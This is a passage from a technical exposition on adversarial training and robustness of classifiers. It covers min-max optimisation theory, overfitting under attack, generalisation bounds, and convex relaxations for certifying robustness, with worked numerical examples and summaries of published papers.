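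| 2 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 9.62 |
| 4 | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 9.22 |
| 7 | (−0.1, −0.2) | 0 | 8.65 |
| 10 | (−0.1, −0.3) | −0.1 | 8.10 |

The loss rises at first, but the distance falls at every step. After ten steps, θ has moved exactly in the direction (−1, −3). Seven steps used the gradient (1, 0) and three used (−2, 1), so the average gradient is (0.1, 0.3).

Let θ′ now be the best parameters, D the initial distance to them, and S the largest gradient length along the way. Adding up the inequality over k steps shows that the best θ the method visits has a worst-case loss within D²/(2kη) + ηS²/2 of the minimum. With D = S = 1, this gap is at most 0.01 after 10,000 steps of size η = 0.01.

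If every inner search finds a disturbance whose loss is within e of the maximum, the same derivation gives a bound that is larger by only e. For a neural network, we usually don't know e. In the three-unit network, a search returned a hinge loss of 0.4 instead of 1.3, so e was 0.9.

### What remains without convexity

The proof breaks down for networks because the linear lower bound can fail. One example is a network with a single hidden unit and the score relu(w·x), trained with the squared loss on x = 1, y = 1, under input disturbances of up to 0.1. For every negative w, the unit is inactive and the worst-case loss is 1. Between w = 0 and w = 1, the worst-case loss is (1 − 0.9w)², which reaches its minimum of 0.01 at w = 1. At w = −1 the gradient is zero, so the lower bound would require 0 ≥ 1 − 0.01, which is false. Training that starts there never changes w, even though we know the worst-case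 loss exactly. In a large network, other units are usually still active, so training is less likely to stop completely, but no general proof can rule it out.

What theory can still offer is a point where the worst-case loss is nearly flat. Even "nearly flat" needs care at a kink, since |θ| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at its minimum. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, therefore use a standard smoothed version of φ, the Moreau envelope:

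φ_λ(θ) = min over z of φ(z) + ‖z − θ‖²/(2λ).

For φ(θ) = |θ| and λ = 0.5, the envelope is θ² near zero. At θ = 0.01 its slope is 0.02, which correctly indicates that a minimum is close.

This approach works if g is concave in δ and its gradient is Lipschitz in (θ, δ) with some constant L. Then φ is weakly convex, meaning that φ(θ) + (L/2)‖θ‖² is convex. Any kinks in φ can therefore only point downwards, like the kink in |θ| at zero.

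Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, algorithms of the usual kind need a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/τ³ to reduce the envelope's slope to a tolerance τ, or 1/τ⁶ if the gradients are noisy. Known algorithms achieve these rates, apart from a logarithmic factor in the noiseless case. A tolerance ten times smaller therefore requires about a thousand times as many evaluations, or a million times as many with noise. For ordinary smooth non-convex minimisation, the corresponding rates are 1/τ² and 1/τ⁴.

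ReLU networks violate both assumptions. Their loss is generally not concave in δ, and its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. In the one-unit network, the slope of the worst-case loss drops from 0 to −1.8 at w = 0. Adding a quadratic term can't remove this drop, so φ isn't even weakly convex. A guarantee of reaching a flat point would be weak anyway, since w = −1 is flat and has a loss of 1.

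### When the inner search is also inexact

Liang and colleagues state a version of Danskin's theorem for non-smooth functions, including ReLU networks. It still needs an optimal disturbance, and they warn that a suboptimal one can give a gradient of zero, which stops training. This happens if we add 0.5 to the margin of the three-unit network. The search that goes right then ends at δ = 1 with a margin of 1.1 and a hinge loss of zero, so the example contributes nothing to the update, even though at δ = −1 the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.8.

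Mądry and colleagues defend inexact searches by considering only a smaller set of disturbances, within which the local maximum that PGD found is the global one. Training then makes progress against an attacker limited to that set. Apart from the error in the corollary, this defence has the problem that the smaller set may change at every update, so a thousand updates could each lower a different function without lowering the worst-case loss over the whole ball.

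*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes adversarial training more cautiously, as a heuristic. It notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the inner search is inexact, but that the method works well in practice.

### Saddle points and local solutions

Another way to define a solution is to treat the problem as a game between the learner and the attacker. At a saddle point, or Nash equilibrium, θ minimises g for the given δ and δ maximises g for the given θ, so neither player can do better by moving alone. If g is convex in θ and concave in δ, and each variable ranges over a closed, bounded convex set, a saddle point exists and the order of moves makes no difference.

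Neither is true in general. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example sin(θ + δ). Whoever moves last can choose the sum freely, so the value is 1 if the attacker moves last and −1 if the learner does. The function therefore has no global or local saddle point. Jin and colleagues stress that adversarial training is a sequential game in which the learner moves first, so a saddle point is the wrong solution concept.

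The right solution is a global minimax point, a θ that minimises φ together with a δ that maximises g at that θ. Such a point exists if g is continuous and both variables range over closed and bounded sets, but finding it is NP-hard in general. This difficulty motivates the definition of a local minimax point, where δ must locally maximise g at the given θ, and no small change in θ may lower the loss once the attacker has responded with a small change in δ. The limit on the attacker's change must shrink to zero as the limit on the learner's change does.

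The function −θ² + 5θδ − δ² has a local minimax point at (0, 0). This is not a saddle point, because if δ stays at 0, the learner can lower the value to −0.01 by moving to θ = 0.1. But the attacker can respond with δ = 0.25, which raises the value to 0.0525. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes the learner at a local minimax point as doing "infinitesimal robust optimization", which is much weaker than protection against every disturbance in a ball.

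Local minimax points need not exist either. Let g be δ² − 2θδ, with both variables between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is 1 + 2|θ|, so the best parameter is θ = 0, with δ = 1 or δ = −1. If the attacker is at δ = 1 and can move only slightly, the learner seems to gain by moving to θ = 0.1, where the loss at δ = 1 falls from 1 to 0.8. The attacker's best response is to jump to δ = −1, where the loss is 1.2, but the local definition does not allow that jump. The true solution therefore fails the local test, and no other point passes it.

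Adversarial training is closely related to gradient descent ascent, which alternates descent steps for the learner with ascent steps for the attacker. Jin and colleagues show that, under idealised settings, the method's stable limit points are local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. This result describes where the method can converge, but the method may cycle instead of converging.

### How hard even a local solution is to find

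Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021) proved that finding even an approximate local saddle point of a smooth function under linear constraints is PPAD-complete when the tolerances guarantee that such a point exists. This makes the problem as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. They also proved, without relying on any unproven assumption, that a method that only evaluates the function and its gradient may need exponentially many evaluations.

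For ordinary minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds points where the gradient of a smooth function is nearly zero in polynomial time. But the hardness result does not transfer directly to adversarial training. It concerns saddle points rather than minimax points, and its constraints link the two players' variables, whereas the permitted disturbances of an image do not depend on the network's weights.

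Recent positive results rely on extra structure. In *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the uncertainty set with a finite random sample. If every permitted disturbance lies within a distance β of some sampled one, the largest sampled loss falls below the worst-case loss by at most a multiple of β. They improve each sample with, in effect, one gradient step, which reduces the error to at most a multiple of β², though the result is still a lower bound on the worst-case loss. They tested the method on an artificial problem and on robust logistic regression with two small datasets, where it achieved lower average robust test losses than plain sampling.

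The theorem assumes that the loss has continuous second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack. For images, the number of samples is a more serious obstacle. If we split the disturbance range of each of 784 pixels into two halves and place one sample at the centre of every resulting cell, we need 2^784 samples, and some disturbances are still an ℓ2 distance of 14ε from the nearest sample.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that alternating gradient steps find an approximate saddle point in certain games between two wide two-layer networks. Each player adjusts the weights of one network, and the game must be convex in one network's output and concave in the other's. Ignoring constants, the required width is n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input length. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this is about 280 billion hidden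 units.

The activation functions must be twice differentiable, which excludes the ReLU, although the results extend to smooth approximations of it. The setting also differs from adversarial training, where the attacker chooses an input rather than the weights of a second network. The paper also covers games in which both players choose inputs to fixed random networks, but not games in which one player chooses weights and the other chooses inputs.

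### Sudden collapse under one-step attacks

Min-max training fails most clearly in practice when it uses a single sign step for the inner maximisation. Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network this way at a radius of 8/255. It correctly classified 90.3 per cent of undisturbed test images and 95.1 per cent of images disturbed by one sign step. Its accuracy under PGD was 0.0 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for an ordinary network under 20 steps of PGD.

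The network did better on attacked images than on clean ones, which is suspicious. Madry and colleagues explain that the one-step attack produces a very restricted set of disturbances, to which the network can overfit. In the three-unit network, too, the measured loss can fall without any gain in robustness. A sign step from just right of zero ends at δ = 1, where the hinge loss is 0.4. If training changes the first unit's weight from −0.4 to 0, this loss drops to zero, but the worst-case loss, at δ = −1, remains 1.3.

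Cevher, Chrysos and colleagues (2024) describe the collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting, as an abrupt drop in test accuracy under attack, sometimes to zero. They contrast it with training on multi-step attacks, after which the loss is close to linear around each input. That fits the earlier finding that a sign step is exact for linear scores. With more steps, the inner search is less likely to miss a damaging disturbance, but each step requires another gradient computation, so an update with seven steps needs eight instead of the two needed with one step.

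### Combining several worst disturbances

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction to remedy the flaw in the corollary. It collects several disturbances from repeated attacks and looks for a direction that lowers the loss for all of them at once. In the two-parameter example, the disturbances δ = 0 and δ = 1 would be enough to find the direction (−1, −3).

In experiments on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster than with ordinary PGD training, and training was more stable. The accepted version of the paper restricts this advantage to the early stages of training, in networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using statistics of the current batch. For ReLU networks with batch normalisation, PGD training still worked better. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain this. One possible reason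 is that convex problems can be solved without reducing the loss at every step, so correcting the direction may fix a problem that rarely limits training.

A later test on text classifiers gives another reason for caution. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), with Cevher again a co-author, trained a language model to classify film reviews and attacked it by replacing words. The table gives the percentage of reviews the model classified correctly under two such attacks, TextFooler and PWWS.

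| Training method | No attack | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| PGD on word vectors | 88.2 | 19.9 | 26.7 |
| Danskin's Descent Direction | 87.9 | 56.5 | 61.1 |
| Ordinary, with normalised gradients | 88.6 | 47.2 | 53.0 |
| Ordinary, with scores scaled up afterwards | 89.0 | 54.4 | 59.3 |

The new method appears to triple the model's robustness, but most of this gain disappeared once Raina and colleagues corrected the model's overconfidence. As in the earlier example of gradient masking, the model is too confident for the attack to find which changes help. Multiplying the ordinary model's scores by a large constant also appears to triple its robustness. Raina and colleagues traced the new method's overconfidence to the step in which the descent method rescales its gradients to a standard length. They did not test image classifiers, so their result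 does not directly undermine the CIFAR-10 experiments.

### Different objectives for learner and attacker

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, see the main flaw elsewhere. The attacker wants a wrong classification, but adversarial training makes it maximise the cross-entropy loss. With more than two classes the two aims can conflict. Suppose there are ten classes, the first is correct, and the attacker must choose between two disturbances:

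- A gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each.
- B gives the correct class 0.49, one other class 0.51, and the rest zero.

The cross-entropy loss is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B, so the attacker chooses A, even though only B makes the classifier wrong.

Robey and colleagues conclude that using such a loss "voids all guarantees" of robustness. This is too strong if the maximisation is exact. If the network answers wrongly, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. A worst-case cross-entropy below 0.69 therefore guarantees that no permitted disturbance can cause a mistake. The guarantee disappears only when the worst-case loss is at least 0.69, as it is here.

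In their formulation, the attacker chooses the disturbance that maximises a wrong class's lead in score over the correct class, and the learner minimises the cross-entropy loss at that disturbance. If the largest possible lead is positive, the disturbance causes a mistake, and if it is negative, no permitted disturbance does. Their attack, BETA, searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the disturbance with the largest lead, so it needs nine searches for ten classes.

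BETA matched AutoAttack's results on robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Training with BETA gave about the same robustness as standard methods and avoided robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images declines late in training. The similar robustness suggests that the mismatch between the two objectives was not what limited standard methods.

The new formulation does not solve the inner problem, because each search must still maximise a non-concave function, and the test for mistakes is valid only at the true maximum. Danskin's theorem also no longer applies, because the attacker does not maximise the learner's loss. The gradient at a fixed disturbance can therefore differ from the true slope of the learner's objective, even when the best disturbance is unique.

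### Training usually lowers the measured loss anyway

Mądry and colleagues answer doubts about their corollary with experimental evidence. The training loss under PGD fell steadily, and they took this as evidence that they were solving the min-max problem. Given this result, a step that occasionally raises the worst-case loss need not worry us much. Ordinary network training uses a few examples at a time, so its steps do not always lower the average loss either.

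But the measured loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and one-step training can reduce the measured loss without making the network more robust. The evidence that PGD training improves robustness therefore comes from the earlier tests with stronger attacks and the proofs for small networks.

Neither kind of evidence shows how close the parameters are to the best ones. For a convex model, the linear lower bounds would show how much further the worst-case loss could fall. A network's training curve may level off because training has reached the best parameters, or only because it has reached a flat region like the one around w = −1.

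## From training points to new inputs

Min-max training protects each training input within its uncertainty set, but a new input usually lies outside all of these sets. Consider a classifier that gives the correct label within ε of each training input and the label +1 everywhere else. If the ε-balls around training inputs with different labels don't overlap, no permitted disturbance of the training data can cause a mistake, even though the classifier has learned nothing about any other input.

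Neural networks show a milder version of this failure. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under PGD attack was about 96 per cent on the training images but 47 per cent on the test images.

The earlier calculation with Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a trained classifier, because it assumed that the classifier was fixed before the examples were drawn. Training chooses a classifier that does well on those examples, so its training error is a biased estimate of its error on new inputs. A generalisation guarantee therefore has to hold simultaneously for every classifier that training might return.

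### Test inputs as disturbed training inputs

Xu and colleagues use robust optimisation to prove such a guarantee for support vector machines. They treat each test input as a disturbed copy of some training input:

1. Draw n training examples and n test examples independently from the same distribution, with all inputs in a bounded region.
2. Divide the region into cubes of side r/√d, where d is the number of input numbers. Two points in the same cube are at most r apart in the ℓ2 norm.
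3. Within each cube, pair training examples with test examples of the same label, using each example at most once.
4. Let γ be the share of test examples left without a partner.

If a cube contains 12 training and 9 test examples with the label +1, it gives nine pairs. Each paired test input equals its partner plus a disturbance of length at most r, so the disturbances add up to at most nr. One half of the proof of the equivalence theorem, which needs no condition on the data, then bounds the hinge losses of the paired test examples. If we count every unpaired example as a mistake,

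share of test mistakes ≤ γ + r‖w‖₂ + average training hinge loss.

A norm-regularised support vector machine with a total budget of nr minimises the last two terms. The bound holds for every w and b at once because the pairing does not depend on the classifier. For any fixed r, γ tends to zero as n grows, since the training and test sets then have nearly the same proportion of examples in each cube.

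The kernel version needs nearby inputs to have nearby features. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. The classifier can fit its training data almost perfectly, but its score at any new input is the constant b, and the test error stays as high as 50 per cent. With a smooth kernel that can approximate every continuous function, and with r shrinking slowly enough as n grows, the error rate converges to the lowest that any classifier can achieve, a property statisticians call consistency.

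Consistency concerns undisturbed test inputs, but the same pairing also covers disturbed ones. If an attacker moves a test input by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm, the moved input is still within r + ε of its partner, so we replace r with r + ε in the bound. The assumption that both sets come from the same distribution matters more. If a spammer starts writing a new kind of email, the pairing fails no matter how many old emails the filter was trained on.

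The bound also needs an enormous amount of data when inputs have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues show that, with T combinations of cube and label, γ reaches λ with probability at most 2^(T+1)·e^(−nλ²/8). For a single input number between 0 and 1 and r = 0.1, T is 20, and about 14,000 examples keep γ below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The number of examples required, n, grows in proportion to T, which exceeds 10^1134 for 784 pixels and r = 1.

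Xu and colleagues conclude that regularised support vector machines generalise well because they are robust. Their proof shows that robustness is enough to explain consistency as the amount of data grows without limit, but it doesn't explain good results on a few thousand examples, for which bounds based on the size of the weights are far more informative.

### Can the pairing argument serve a network?

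The pairing itself does not require a linear classifier. For any classifier and any loss that is never below the 0-1 loss, the share of test mistakes is at most γ plus the worst-case training loss over ℓ2 balls of radius r. So a network with a small worst-case loss over wide enough balls would also do well on new inputs, given enough data.

For the support vector machine, the term r‖w‖₂ bounds the increase in loss caused by the disturbances. A network has no such formula, and the loss that PGD finds is only a lower bound on the worst case. One could replace ‖w‖₂ with a number Λ such that moving the input never changes the score by more than Λ times the distance moved. But the smallest such Λ is hard to compute for a large network, and simple upper bounds on it are often very loose. The radius is also a problem, because r must be large enough to reach most test inputs, while ε is normally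 so small that a person would hardly notice the change.

### Complexity bounds for linear models

Most generalisation bounds avoid pairing and measure how flexible a class of functions is. The Rademacher complexity does this by giving each training input a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and asking how closely some function in the class can follow the signs:

average over the signs of the largest value of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))/n over all functions h in the class.

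A single fixed function has complexity 0, because the random signs cancel on average. A class of functions with values ±1 that can match every pattern of signs has complexity 1. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − η, every function's expected loss exceeds its average training loss by at most twice the complexity of the losses plus 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n)). Yin and colleagues point out that this bound still applies if we replace each loss with the worst-case loss.

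For linear models, the worst-case margin is known exactly, so its complexity is easy to bound. Let ‖w‖₂ be at most M, ‖w‖* at most M*, and every input's ℓ2 length at most R. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, show that the gap between the expected and average worst-case loss is at most

2MR/√n + εM*/√n + 3√(ln(2/η)/(2n)).

This holds for losses between 0 and 1 that never change faster than the margin, such as the hinge loss capped at 1. The disturbance contributes only the middle term. It subtracts the same amount, ε‖w‖*, from every margin, and the sum of n random signs is typically only about √n.

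For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, with M = 1, R = 10 and ℓ∞ disturbances of up to 0.1, the dual norm ‖w‖₁ is at most 28. At 95 per cent confidence, the three terms are 0.082, 0.011 and 0.017, so the gap is at most 0.11. The pairing argument would need an impossible amount of data to give a meaningful bound for the same images.

Khim and Loh conclude that disturbances have a fairly limited effect on generalisation. Yin and colleagues emphasise that under ℓ∞ attacks the complexity unavoidably depends on the input length, unless the ℓ1 norm of the weights is bounded. These statements are compatible because Khim and Loh's bound contains this dependence in M*, which was √784 = 28 in the example.

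Yin and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound and show that disturbances never reduce the complexity. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the analysis to every ℓp norm and shows exactly when the extra factor appears.

### Why the bounds for networks are loose

Khim and Loh bound a network's worst-case loss using a "tree transform", which lets the attacker choose a separate disturbance for every path from the input to the output. A network with two hidden layers of two units each has four such paths, and one with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each has a billion. The loss of the transformed network is never below the true worst-case loss, but it can be much higher, because a real disturbance has to be the same on every path.

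They then bound the complexity of the transformed networks by a product of layer norms, where a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its units. The earlier three-unit network illustrates both steps. Its true worst-case margin is −0.3. If each unit can have its own disturbance, the margin falls to −0.9, as it did when we bounded the units separately. If we use only the weights, the score changes by at most 0.4 + 0.2 + 3 = 3.6 per unit of disturbance, so the margin could be as low as −2.6.

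The product grows quickly with depth. Five layers with norm 3 give 243, which nearly cancels the division by √n ≈ 245 for 60,000 examples, even before we include the other factors in the bound. For a loss that never exceeds 1, a bound of around 1 on the gap is worthless. Doubling all five norms would multiply the bound by 32, and we would need 1,024 times as many examples to compensate.

The bound shrinks like 1/√n, as it does without disturbances, a point Khim and Loh stress. But the ordinary bounds for networks contain similar products, so matching their order is not much of an achievement.

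Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity of networks under ℓ∞ attacks also depends explicitly on the input length. Their upper bound covers only ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and it uses a larger loss from a convex relaxation in place of the worst-case loss. This bound does not depend explicitly on input length if the ℓ1 norms of the first layer's weights are limited. In their experiments, an ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between training and test error under attack.

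### How much more data robustness can require

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robust learning needs more data for a simple distribution, which an upper bound on the gap cannot show. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is y·μ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. The vector μ has d entries and length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1, and σ is proportional to d^(1/4).

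The learner can average the vectors yᵢxᵢ and use the result as w. If σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99 per cent accuracy on undisturbed inputs. Under ℓ∞ disturbances of a fixed size ε up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99 per cent robust accuracy.

The formula for the worst disturbance explains the difference. With a single example, w is mostly noise. In the ordinary margin w·x this noise largely cancels, but in the attacker's gain, ε‖w‖₁, every noisy entry counts in full. The table gives approximate values for d = 10,000, σ = 5, ε = 0.25 and every entry of μ equal to 1:

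| Training examples | Average margin, no attack | Standard deviation of the margin | Reduction by the worst disturbance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,200 | 47% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,840 | 7,300 | 93% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 5,400 | 99.97% |

With one example, the accuracy on undisturbed inputs is already above 99.99 per cent.

Schmidt and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better, even if it returns a nonlinear classifier. If the entries of μ are random and the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d, the expected robust error is nearly one half. With so few examples, the learner's best estimate of μ has only small entries. A disturbance of size ε, which need not depend on the classifier, can cancel this estimate in both classes and leave the learner with no information to tell them apart.

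The answer depends heavily on the distribution. In a second model, every input entry is +1 or −1 and agrees with a class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. If τ = 0.1, an entry averages 0.2 in the direction of its class, so the average margin of a linear classifier is at most 0.2‖w‖₁. A disturbance of 0.3 per entry can reduce the margin by 0.3‖w‖₁, so no amount of data can make a linear classifier robust against it. But if we first round every entry to the nearer of +1 and −1, we remove any disturbance below 1. One example is then enough for robust accuracy whenever d is large enough for one example to give good ordinary accuracy. The restriction to linear models made the min-max problem convex, but here it also prevents robustness.

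MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding such a thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the data it needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10 the layer made no significant difference. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Their experiments support the claim that robustness requires more data, but we can't use the theorem about Gaussian inputs to calculate how much more is needed for photographs.

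### Robust overfitting

Longer training can also widen the gap. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks against PGD. On CIFAR-10, they used ten attack steps at a radius of 8/255 and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of the parameter updates, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. The test error under attack fell to 43.2 per cent shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end of training, while the training loss under attack kept falling.

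| Dataset and limit | Lowest test error under attack | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are image collections with 100 and 1,000 classes. Rice and colleagues call the pattern robust overfitting and distinguish it from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse under one-step attacks. In ordinary training of deep networks, by contrast, the test error usually keeps falling or levels off.

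The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked the error on them and kept the version of the network with the lowest error. A smaller network chosen this way had a test error under attack of 46.9 per cent, almost as low as the 46.7 per cent they got by using the test set itself to choose the version. Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of a newer method, TRADES, whose published error of 43.4 per cent came from a network saved early in training. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3 per cent on the same architecture and under the same attack.

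Other remedies did worse than early stopping when training ran to the end. The final error was 55.2 per cent with an ℓ2 penalty on the weights, 53.0 per cent with an ℓ1 penalty, and 48.8 and 49.1 per cent with two methods that alter the training images. Only additional data clearly improved on early stopping, which fits the finding that robustness needs more data. With 500,000 more images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the lowest error was 40.2 per cent, but the error fluctuated so much that the average at the end was 47.1 per cent.

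The number of parameters does not seem to be the cause. Wider networks reached lower errors under attack, but the error rose again late in training at every width.

PGD gives only a lower bound on the true robust error, but the increase still shows that a network with a lower worst-case training loss, as measured by PGD, may classify new inputs less well. Even a method that minimised the worst-case training loss exactly might need early stopping or some other restraint.

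### Which optimal linear classifier does training find?

The same difficulty occurs in convex problems when many classifiers are optimal. Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1, 1, 1) with label +1, and disturbances may have ℓ∞ norm up to 0.5. Many weight vectors give zero worst-case hinge loss. The one with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (0.5, 0.167, 0.167, 0.167), and the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (0.667, 0, 0, 0).

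Suppose the true label is the sign of the first input number, and take the new input (0.9, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3). Both solutions are optimal on the training data, but only the ℓ1 solution is robust at this input. A disturbance can reduce the ℓ2 solution's margin from 0.3 to −0.2, while the ℓ1 solution's margin of 0.6 cannot fall below 0.27.

The training algorithm determines which solution we get, an effect called its implicit bias. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, analyse linear classifiers on data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. They minimise the worst-case exponential loss, e^(−m + ε‖w‖*), in the idealised limit of infinitely small steps. Gradient descent then approaches the direction of the robust separator with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with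 the largest gradient entry at each step, approaches the direction of one with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

In simulations with inputs of 512 numbers each, the two algorithms generalised about equally well in ordinary training when both the true weights and the inputs had few zeros. In min-max training against ℓ∞ disturbances with few examples, the gap between training and test accuracy was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for the other algorithm.

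Tsilivis and colleagues find that a small ℓ2 norm can be better than a small ℓ1 norm, even against ℓ∞ attacks, when the inputs have few non-zero entries but the true weights have many. The choice of norm makes no difference at the largest ε for which the data remain separable, because only one separating direction is left.

Convexity can even be a disadvantage. Tsilivis and colleagues replace each weight w_j with u_j² − v_j² and run gradient descent on u and v. The model can represent exactly the same linear classifiers, but the training problem is no longer convex. In their simulations, this model generalised much better under ℓ∞ attacks than the original, because gradient descent on u and v tends towards weights with a small ℓ1 norm. Their proof shows only that gradient descent converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum.

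The training algorithm mattered for networks too. Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to distinguish handwritten 2s from 7s, using 250 images and disturbances of up to 0.2. Updating the weights by the signs of their gradients gave a test accuracy under attack about 4 percentage points higher than gradient descent did, though both methods reached 100 per cent on the training images. The sign updates also avoided robust overfitting, and the researchers suggest that an algorithm's bias late in training may cause or reduce it. Gradient descent did better for convolutional networks, so the results do not favour one algorithm in general.

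### When robust training or more data makes things worse

Min-max training can lower robust accuracy when data are scarce. Clarysse and colleagues (2023) prove this for linear classifiers under attacks that directly weaken the signal. Suppose the first input number is 5 for the label +1 and −5 for the label −1, and the other 10,000 are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The attacker can change the first number by up to 3, so its sign always matches the true label.

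With 100 training examples, the ordinary classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin has a robust accuracy of about 84 per cent. Maximising the worst-case margin instead lowers this to about 66 per cent. In training, the attack shrinks the useful signal from 5 to 2, so the classifier gives more weight to noise that happens to separate these examples. With 900 examples, the accuracies are about 99.9 and 90 per cent respectively. Clarysse and colleagues observed the same effect on images when the attack removed information about the class, for example by masking part of the picture. With enough data, adversarial training helped again.

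*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2021) proves that additional data can make a robust linear classifier worse on undisturbed inputs. In the simplest case, the input x is a single number with mean y and standard deviation 2, the loss is −y·w·x, and w must lie between −1 and 1. Min-max training returns w = 1 if the average of yᵢxᵢ exceeds ε, w = −1 if it is below −ε, and w = 0 otherwise.

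With ε = 1.5, the average weight is about 0.30 for four training examples, 0.16 for 16 and 0.006 for 100. With more data, the average of yᵢxᵢ gets closer to its true value of 1, which is below ε, so the classifier increasingly ignores its input. The test loss without an attack therefore rises towards zero. An attacker with ε = 1.5 can more than cancel the average difference between the classes, so ignoring the input is the right response to such an attack. For ε slightly below 1, the test loss first falls, then rises and finally falls again as the training set grows. For small ε, more data always help.

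## Upper bounds on the worst case through convex relaxation

Proving that a network withstands every permitted disturbance requires an upper bound on its worst-case loss, because an attack can only reveal failures. Convex relaxation provides this bound by replacing the set of outputs that the network can produce under those disturbances with a larger, convex set, over which the margin is easy to minimise. The smallest margin in the larger set is never above the true smallest margin, so if it is positive, no permitted disturbance can cause a mistake.

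In the earlier network with three hidden units, the margin is

f(δ) = 1 − 0.4·relu(δ) + 0.2·relu(−δ) − 3·relu(−δ − 0.5).

If |δ| is at most 0.8, the worst margin is 0.26, at δ = −0.8, so the classification is safe. The task is to prove this without trying every δ.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, one layer at a time. A linear layer's output is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and inputs with negative weights are at their upper limits. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits on its output. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

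| Unit | Output weight | Range before the ReLU | Range after the ReLU | Lowest contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(δ) | −0.4 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.32 |
| relu(−δ) | 0.2 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0 |
| relu(−δ − 0.5) | −3 | −1.3 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | −0.9 |

Adding these contributions to the constant 1 gives a lower bound of −0.22. This doesn't certify the example, because the true margin could be positive or negative. As before, the bound is loose because no single disturbance activates both the first and the third unit. Intervals certify this example for radii up to about 0.735, but the classification is actually safe up to 0.893. In deeper networks the error accumulates, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

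### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each unit's output depends on its input. Suppose the input a of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the ReLU over this range consists of two line segments, and the smallest convex set that contains them is a triangle:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, and z ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l),

where z is the unit's output. If l and u have the same sign, the unit cannot switch and the relaxation is exact.

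*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) replaces every ReLU in a network with three linear inequalities. The linear layers remain as equations, so finding the smallest margin in the relaxed network is a linear program. With ten classes, each image requires nine programs, one per wrong class, and the image is safe if all nine minima are positive.

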